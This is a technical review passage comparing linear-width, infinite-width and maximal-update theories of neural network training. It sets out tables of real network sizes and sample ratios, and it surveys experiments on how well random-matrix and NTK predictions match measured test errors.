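Supporters of linear width argue mainly against infinite width. Real widths are not a high power of the sample size, so a theory should not have to assume that they are. Keeping the ratios n/d and N/d finite also preserves effects that vanish in other limits. Liao and Mahoney give double descent as the most striking example, because it cannot be seen when n is much larger than d. Finally, features can change at linear width, for example after a large gradient step.

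Wang and colleagues argue only that linear width approximates real datasets and networks better than infinite width does, and they concede that linear width is "somewhat impractical".

Moniri and Hassani also argue against the opposite assumption, that N is far below d. They consider such narrow networks unrealistic because modern systems are often highly overparameterized. They add that many practical questions about how to scale a network's parameters arise only when the width is large. They see linear width as a middle ground, where a network is overparameterized but does not reduce to a fixed kernel.

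### The sizes of real networks

Comparing these assumptions with real networks requires choosing what to count as N, d and a sample. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image. A filter is the closest thing to a neuron, so N is the number of filters or neurons in the widest hidden layer. A language model represents each token, which is a word or part of a word, as a vector between layers, and N is the length of that vector. In the table, every training token counts as a sample, and d is the same vector length because these vectors are the input to each layer.

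*Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions* (Kim, Sun and Liang, 2026) examines four well-known image networks, two of which are in the table. The language models are a small GPT-style model that Lauditi and colleagues trained on 4 billion tokens, and two open-weight models from 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.

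| Network and data | n | d | N | n/d | N/d | n/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation by Wang and colleagues | 2000 | 1000 | 1500 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 3072 | 512 | 16 | 0.17 | 98 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.28 million | 150,528 | 512 | 8.5 | 0.003 | 2500 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 1.28 million | 150,528 | 4096 | 8.5 | 0.03 | 310 |
| Small GPT-style model | 4 billion | 1536 | 1536 | 2.6 million | 1 | 2.6 million |
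| Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion | 7168 | 7168 | 2.2 billion | 1 | 2.2 billion |
| Qwen3-32B | 36 trillion | 5120 | 5120 | 7 billion | 1 | 7 billion |

The image networks have widths between n^0.44 and n^0.59, where n is the sample size, and the language models have widths between n^0.27 and n^0.33. Linear width corresponds to n¹, and the best NTK bounds for arbitrary data correspond to about n². Linear width is therefore closer to practice, but both assume networks wider than the ones people train.

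Linear-width theory matches practice best on n/d for images, where the ratios of 8.5 and 16 are easy to simulate. The match for N/d is poor. An ImageNet picture has 37 times as many values as VGG16 has neurons in its widest layer, and 294 times as many as ResNet-18 has filters. By Moniri and Hassani's definition, these networks are narrow. However, the pixel count overstates d, because each filter takes input from only a small patch of the previous layer's output. Each filter in ResNet-18's last layers has 4608 inputs, and using that number as d would make N/d one ninth.

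Overparameterization, which depends on the number of weights, also varies. ResNet-18 has about 11.5 million weights, or 230 per training image on CIFAR-10 but only 9 on ImageNet. Language models have fewer weights than training tokens, with about 15 tokens per weight for Kimi K2 and 1100 for Qwen3-32B. Moniri and Hassani's premise therefore holds for the image networks but not for these language models, at least if each token counts as a sample.

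### How width grows with the data

Kim and colleagues call the image networks "sublinear", but a single network and dataset do not determine a growth rate. Scaling studies provide better evidence because they compare many model sizes. Kim and colleagues cite two such studies and calculate that width could grow like n^0.5 from one and n^0.68 from the other.

The exponent is 0.5 because the number of weights grows like N² at fixed depth. If data and weights grow in proportion, as the most efficient use of computing power requires, N grows like √n. When d grows with N, n is then proportional to d². The results on NTK spectra and optimal learning with about as many samples as weights therefore describe the growth of language models better than the results with n proportional to d.

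Wide networks do not always predict better. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, the labels came from a network with 20 inputs and two hidden layers of five neurons each. With 500 samples, a network with 1,000 neurons per layer had a mean squared test error of 0.21, compared with 0.08 for one with ten neurons per layer. With 50,000 samples, both errors were 0.01.

They attribute such failures to poor feature learning, and another of their experiments shows that the learning rate can be responsible. They trained a network with 5000 hidden neurons on 4000 images of handwritten digits. At a learning rate of 0.001, its test loss was 0.523 after 4000 passes through the data and still 0.497 after 100,000. At a learning rate of 0.01, it was 0.048 after 4000 passes. All the runs fitted the training data.

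### What counts as a sample in text

For text, the ratios depend heavily on how n and d are defined. Tokens in the same passage are not independent, so one could instead treat a sequence of 4096 tokens as one sample. Qwen3-32B's training data would then contain about 9 billion samples. If the input is the whole sequence of token vectors, d is 4096 × 5120, or about 21 million, and n/d falls from 7 billion to about 420. The width N does not change, so n/N falls only to about 1.7 million.

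One could also represent each token by a one-hot vector with one coordinate per vocabulary entry. Unlike Gaussian inputs, these vectors are exactly perpendicular for different tokens and identical for repeated occurrences of the same token.

The ratio N/d is the one that transfers well to language models, whose standard architecture is the transformer. Each layer of the transformers that Vyas and coauthors describe below contains a feedforward block, a two-layer network whose hidden layer is four times as wide as its input. Engineers who widen such a model therefore keep N/d fixed within each block, as linear-width theory assumes.

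The number of outputs also matters. Most linear-width results are for networks with one output or a fixed number of them, whereas a language model has one output per vocabulary entry. Lauditi and colleagues cite a vocabulary of about 50,000 and a width of 768. They suggest that having so many outputs is one reason training reshapes the whole bulk of a language model's weight spectrum, and they propose letting the number of outputs grow in proportion to N as well. For networks with linear activations, they could calculate the resulting spectrum after one gradient step but not after more.

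### Infinite width without frozen features

The argument that infinitely wide networks cannot learn features applies to the NTK scaling. Maximal-update scaling (μP) extends the mean-field scaling to deeper networks and does not have this limitation. According to *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025), Yang and Hu derived μP by searching for scalings of the initial weights and learning rates that produce feature learning at infinite width.

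Whether a scaling is realistic depends on a family of networks of different widths, because a single network does not belong to one scaling or the other. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) points out that every scaling rule contains free constants, which one can choose so that the usual default and the maximal-update scaling agree at any one width. They differ only in what happens when the width changes.

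Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, trained such families of image networks and transformers with maximal-update scaling and looked for the width above which further widening made little difference.

| Data | Training | Sufficient width |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m (5 million images similar to CIFAR-10) | One pass | 128 |
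| ImageNet | Four passes, with heavily altered copies of the images | About 512 |
| Wikitext-103 (text from Wikipedia) | One pass | About 4000 |

Practitioners use widths in this range. Sufficiently wide networks agreed in their training losses, predictions for individual test samples and hidden-layer kernels. Networks with NTK scaling did not show this consistency. On CIFAR-5m, n was about 39,000 times N, so a large n/N does not by itself make the infinite-width limit a bad description.

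The experiments by Vyas and colleagues are probably the strongest evidence against the view that a theory needs finite ratios to be realistic. But the researchers used their widest network in place of a calculated infinite-width limit, so their results show that the networks approach a common behaviour but don't predict that behaviour. Equations for the limit exist, but Lauditi and colleagues note that solving them for realistic tasks is often computationally hard.

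### When finite width starts to matter

Vyas and colleagues found that the agreement between widths broke down as training continued on ImageNet and Wikitext-103, with narrower networks falling behind sooner than wider ones. They caution that their result concerns a fixed training time. It does not cover limits in which training time and width grow together, as happens when engineers train larger models for longer.

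Narrow networks differed from wide ones for two reasons. The first is variance from the random initial weights, which is inversely proportional to the width and can be removed by averaging the predictions of many networks with different initial weights. The second is a bias that remains after averaging. In narrow networks, this bias had a larger effect than the variance, and a single wide network outperformed an average over many narrow ones.

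To find the source of this bias, they studied lazy networks learning a quadratic polynomial. The eigenvalues of the averaged NTK hardly depended on width, but in narrower networks more of the target lay along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, which take longer to learn.

After two passes through ImageNet and one through Wikitext-103, the training loss at width N closely followed C·N^(−β) + D, where the constants C, β and D depended on the task. A standard expansion around the infinite-width limit predicts β = 1, but the fitted exponents differed significantly from 1. So neither that expansion nor the infinite-width limit describes late training.

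Training for many passes over the same data causes further differences. Vyas and colleagues trained networks this way on 200,000 CIFAR-5m images and found that the test errors converged as the width grew, but the tiny remaining training errors did not. When they replaced half the labels in a set of 50,000 images with noise, some averages of narrower networks had lower test error than averages of wider ones.

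In *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022) measured how much data it takes before finite width matters. They trained three-layer ReLU networks to fit polynomials of one projection of the input. For each setting they trained 400 networks, one for each pairing of 20 datasets with 20 sets of initial weights. They defined the onset of finite-width effects as the sample size at which half of the test error comes from the variance between initializations.

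The onset was at n of order √N, far below linear width. On this noiseless task, the infinite-width kernel's error falls like 1/n² and the variance from finite width is of order 1/N, so the two are equal when n² is about N. If the infinite-width error fell more slowly, like n^(−a), the same argument would put the onset at N^(1/a), which is N² for a = 1/2. In the table of real sizes, N² is larger than n for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and VGG16 on ImageNet, but smaller for ResNet-18 on ImageNet and all three language models.

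Montanari and Zhong's theorem does not contradict this. Under the theorem, a linearized network matches its infinite-width kernel when Nd is much larger than n. But the theorem bounds the absolute difference between their errors, and a tiny difference can still be most of the error when the error is close to zero.

In these experiments, feature learning delayed the point at which finite-width networks did worse than the infinite-width kernel. Lazy networks always did worse. Networks with a smaller output scale, which learn features, could beat the kernel over a range of sample sizes before they too fell behind. Atanasov and colleagues saw qualitatively similar effects in wide image networks on CIFAR.

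Language models have much more data for their width, with billions of tokens per unit. Lauditi and colleagues call the infinite-width limit "overly optimistic" about performance when the data are large compared with the model. With so much data, the main constraint on performance is what the model can represent, and infinite width removes that constraint. A theory with a finite n/N can keep it, but their version with finite ratios covers only networks with linear activations.

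### Formulas without fixed ratios

Fixed ratios make exact formulas easier to derive, but they aren't essential. In *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression*, Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz (2024) call the relative scaling of n, N and d "fundamentally artificial", because it is hard to tell which regime a real problem belongs to. They derive a formula for random features regression that uses n and N themselves instead of their limiting ratios. The formula depends on the data only through the eigenvalues κₖ of the infinite-width kernel and the target's coefficients along the corresponding eigenfunctions.

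Let λ be the penalty on the squared length of the output weights when the training objective is the summed squared error and the network has s = 1/√N. The formula starts from a positive number ν, which acts as an effective penalty. Define

T = Σₖ κₖ/(κₖ + ν).

An eigenfunction counts almost fully towards T if its eigenvalue is much larger than ν, and hardly at all if it is much smaller, so T is an effective number of fitted parameters. After some algebra, the equation of Defilippis and colleagues for ν becomes

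(1 − T/n)(1 − T/N) = λ/(nν).

The equation that determines Mei and Montanari's linear-width error is a special case of this one. For isotropic inputs, the kernel has d eigenvalues of size μ₁²/d for the linear functions and many tiny ones that add up to μ\*². Substituting these eigenvalues gives T = gd, the effective number of parameters in the linear-width formula. The input dimension appears only because the eigenvalues for isotropic inputs depend on it.

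For structured data, one inserts different eigenvalues. Suppose that κₖ = 1/k² and that λ is close to zero. Replacing the sums by integrals, the formula for label noise of variance τ² simplifies to an error of

- τ² · N/(n − N) if N is below n,
- τ² · N/(N − n) if N is above n.

The peak at N = n therefore does not depend on isotropic inputs or a fixed ratio n/d. Noise contributes τ² to the error of an infinitely wide network, 1.11τ² when N = 10n, and 2τ² when N = 2n.

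With the right penalty and structured data, a width that grows much more slowly than the sample size n can be enough to reach the best possible error rate. For example, if the eigenvalues fall like k⁻² and the target's coefficients like k^(−1.5), the best possible error falls like n^(−2/3). Defilippis and colleagues show that a width of order n^(1/3) achieves this rate. For n = 50,000, n^(1/3) is about 37.

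The theorem also gives the formula's relative error at finite sizes, which for well-behaved eigenvalues is of order 1/√n + 1/√N, up to logarithms and powers of 1/λ. A relative bound remains useful when the test error becomes very small, whereas an absolute bound may not.

The proof requires a strong assumption about how the eigenfunctions fluctuate, which many nonlinear models do not satisfy. Defilippis and colleagues expect they can weaken this assumption, and found that the formula is accurate beyond the cases the proof covers. The formula assumes the features are independent of the training data, so it does not describe a network that trains all its weights on the same samples.

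### Predicted and measured errors

Linear-width predictions match simulations at modest sizes. The random features formula is accurate with 100 input dimensions and 300 samples, and several other predictions hold at a few hundred dimensions. So the limit does not require unrealistically large networks, but these tests use the same kind of random inputs that the theory assumes. Sahraee-Ardakan and coauthors criticized this assumption because, under it, fixed features do no better than a linear model.

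Defilippis and colleagues tested their formula on real data, using 300 images from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. They computed the features with random first-layer weights and the error function as the activation. As they varied the number of neurons, the measured test errors closely followed the predicted curves for several penalties, including around the interpolation threshold.

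In a larger test, *More Than a Toy* (Wei, Hu and Steinhardt, 2022) ran ridge regression on five image datasets with the NTKs of real image networks. The networks had 18 to 101 layers and were tested both with random weights and after pretraining on ImageNet. The paper predicted the test error with generalized cross-validation, which Adlam and Pennington found to be exact at linear width.

The predictions were accurate over a wide range of sample sizes and penalties. Wei and colleagues also proved that the method works without assuming a proportional limit, as long as the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix follow a random matrix law at fine scales. Their result therefore covers inputs with a few dominant directions and targets that are very complex relative to the kernel.

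Other methods failed on the same data. Many upper bounds on test error grow with the norm of the fitted weight vector divided by √n. For the NTK of a randomly initialized 18-layer network on Fashion-MNIST, this quantity increased with more data while the test error fell. Formulas that use only the eigenvalues also did poorly, because they leave out how well the targets align with the eigenvectors. This alignment was better for pretrained networks, so they predicted better than random networks even though their eigenvalues decayed less favourably.

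These results would matter less if NTK regression performed badly on the tasks. The table compares the share of test images that it misclassifies with the shares for fine-tuning, which continues to train all the weights on the new task, and linear regression on the outputs of the last hidden layer (last column). All three methods use the same pretrained networks.

| Network and data | NTK regression | Fine-tuning | Last layer only |
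|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 6.7% | 4.3% | 14.0% |
| ResNet-50, Flowers-102 | 7.0% | 5.6% | 9.7% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 19.0% | 15.9% | 33.9% |
| ResNet-101, Food-101 | 21.3% | 15.3% | 33.7% |

NTK regression comes within 1.4 to 6 percentage points of fine-tuning, so random matrix theory can predict the error of a reasonably good classifier. But pretraining had already produced the useful features. The theory predicts how well a given kernel will perform but does not explain how training produced that kernel. It also requires the training error as an input, so it cannot predict performance from the architecture and data distribution alone.

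Atanasov and colleagues found a similar connection in networks that learn features, as well as in lazy ones. Regression with the NTK at the end of training had almost the same test error as the network. Most of what is missing is therefore a theory of how the kernel changes during training. At linear width, the exact results on trained features mostly assume Gaussian inputs, and real images can violate such assumptions. Even at initialization, Fan and Wang had to remove the strongest directions from CIFAR-10 images to use their formula for the NTK spectrum.

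### Which analysis gives guarantees

NTK proofs apply more generally than linear-width formulas. They guarantee that, for every n, gradient descent fits almost any dataset in which no two inputs are parallel, once the width exceeds a stated bound. Linear-width formulas give much more precise information, but usually for random inputs and in the limit of infinite n.

The NTK approach also does not require the large powers of n. Later proofs reduced them from n⁶ to about n² for arbitrary data, and to nearly n for random inputs with n proportional to d, so part of linear width's apparent advantage comes from easier data. The linear-width convergence theorem of Wang and colleagues itself combines an NTK technique with Gaussian inputs.

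Kim and colleagues show that if a network's hidden layers together have far fewer neurons than there are samples, the leading eigenvectors of each layer's WᵀW converge to those of the best network. This holds even if the number of weights exceeds the number of samples. The theorem assumes that the best network is unique, apart from symmetries such as reordering the neurons. It also assumes that training finds the weights that fit the data best, which NTK proofs establish rather than assume.

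Learning the right eigenvectors does not guarantee accurate predictions, since small errors in one layer can grow in the next. If the hidden activations vary substantially in all directions, Kim and colleagues' guarantee requires the total width to be well below √n. For ImageNet, √n is about 1100, while ResNet-18 has 4904 filters and output neurons in total and VGG16 has 13,544. The guarantee can cover networks of this size only if their activations are concentrated in a few directions.

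For maximal-update scaling, *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* gives the distance from the infinite-width limit as order 1/√N. If the constant is 1, this is about 4% at N = 512 and 1.6% at N = 4096. Experiments by Vyas and colleagues suggest that the constant grows with training time. *Feature Learning in Wide Neural Networks under μP* (2026) sets out a chain of theorems connecting the existence of the limit to a total error for finite width, data and training time, and notes that earlier theory did not make this connection.
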